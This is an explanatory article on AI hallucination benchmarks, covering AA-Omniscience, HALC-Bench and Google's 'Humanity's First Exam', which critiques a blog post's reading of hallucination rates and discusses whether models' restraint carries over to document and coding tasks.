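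arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post that gives the figures for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, argues that developers gain little from making models larger. It contrasts GLM-5.2's rate of 28% with GPT-5.5's 86% and concludes that GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 3x more". This misreads the measure, which ignores the questions a model gets right. GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. GLM-5.2 would have had to answer only 12% wrongly for the claim to hold, which at its hallucination rate would require an accuracy of 57%, the same as GPT-5.5's. If GLM-5.2 got 30% right, its share wrong would be about 20%, and GPT-5.5 would have made less than twice as many errors.

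The blog post is right that size doesn't prevent guessing. But how readily a model guesses seems to depend more on its later training than on the large amounts of factual text that, according to the post, teach it always to have an answer. xAI, OpenAI and Google each greatly reduced their models' hallucination rates within a few months, and at OpenAI and Google accuracy hardly fell or even rose. Reinforcement learning that penalizes errors has the same effect on small models, but the scores alone can't establish that any of these companies used such a reward.

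### Whether restraint carries over to other tasks

A model that abstains on short expert questions might still make things up when it reads documents or writes code. The blog post includes one small test of this, a request for a Python program with conflicting requirements. DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned for almost four minutes and produced a confident but faulty program. GLM-5.2 took 12 seconds to point out that one of the requirements would make the program lock up. These results are consistent with the two models' hallucination rates, but they come from a single prompt.

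The results from HALC-Bench, which asked about a metric that did not exist in a long document, point the other way.

| Model | Hallucination rate, AA-Omniscience (June 2026) | Invented evidence, HALC-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 18.6% |

GPT-5.5 guessed far more often than Claude Opus 4.8 when it answered from memory, but it invented evidence far less often when it had a document. HALC-Bench has 204 questions, so a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The two tasks require different abilities. A model can search a document to check whether something is missing, but to notice that it doesn't remember something, it has to rely on an internal signal that is often unreliable. On this evidence, a buyer who chose between these two models by their AA-Omniscience rates would pick the wrong one for reviewing documents.

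GPT-5 learned to report when images were missing or browsing tools were broken, but this restraint also transferred only partly, and the model improved only a little on AbstentionBench.

The AA-Omniscience format may make abstention easier, because each question asks for one name, number or date and the prompt offers abstention as an acceptable response. In a biography or a legal memo, the model has to decide in every sentence whether to include a half-remembered detail that nobody specifically asked for. Even with web search, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had high hallucination rates on HalluHard's cited answers. Until someone runs the Gemini 4 models on a comparable test, their 4% rate is evidence mainly about short questions answered from memory.

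### Consistency on easy questions

All of these tests use difficult or obscure material. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, tests whether models reliably get easy questions right. The exam has 544 prompts in families of four closely related variants. In one prompt, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

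The lenient measure of success, family pass@4, requires the model to succeed at least once across repeated attempts and variants, while the strict measure, family pass^4, requires it to succeed every time.

| Top five of 18 models | Score |
|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 96–98% |
| At least one success in a family | 100% |
| Consistent success in a family | 80.5–92.4%, average 85.8% |

Under the strict measure, a model that is right 97% of the time has an 11% chance of at least one mistake in four attempts, if its errors are independent. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reported that a competitor of Google's had the best strict score, 92.4%. The models tested included smaller and faster ones, and the weakest had a gap of 80 percentage points between the two measures.

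These scores don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had failed it at least once in four attempts, and only if the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. Newer models may also score somewhat better simply because the researchers chose prompts that older models had failed.

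Most of the failures are errors of perception, such as miscounting mugs, rather than hallucinations in the sense used here. Visual questions account for 73% of the wrong answers. The top five models succeeded at least once in every question family, which indicates that their remaining errors on easy material come from using an ability inconsistently, much as models fail to recall facts they have stored. A user can often catch such an error by asking again and comparing the answers. More reasoning helped with text and symbols, but much less with images.
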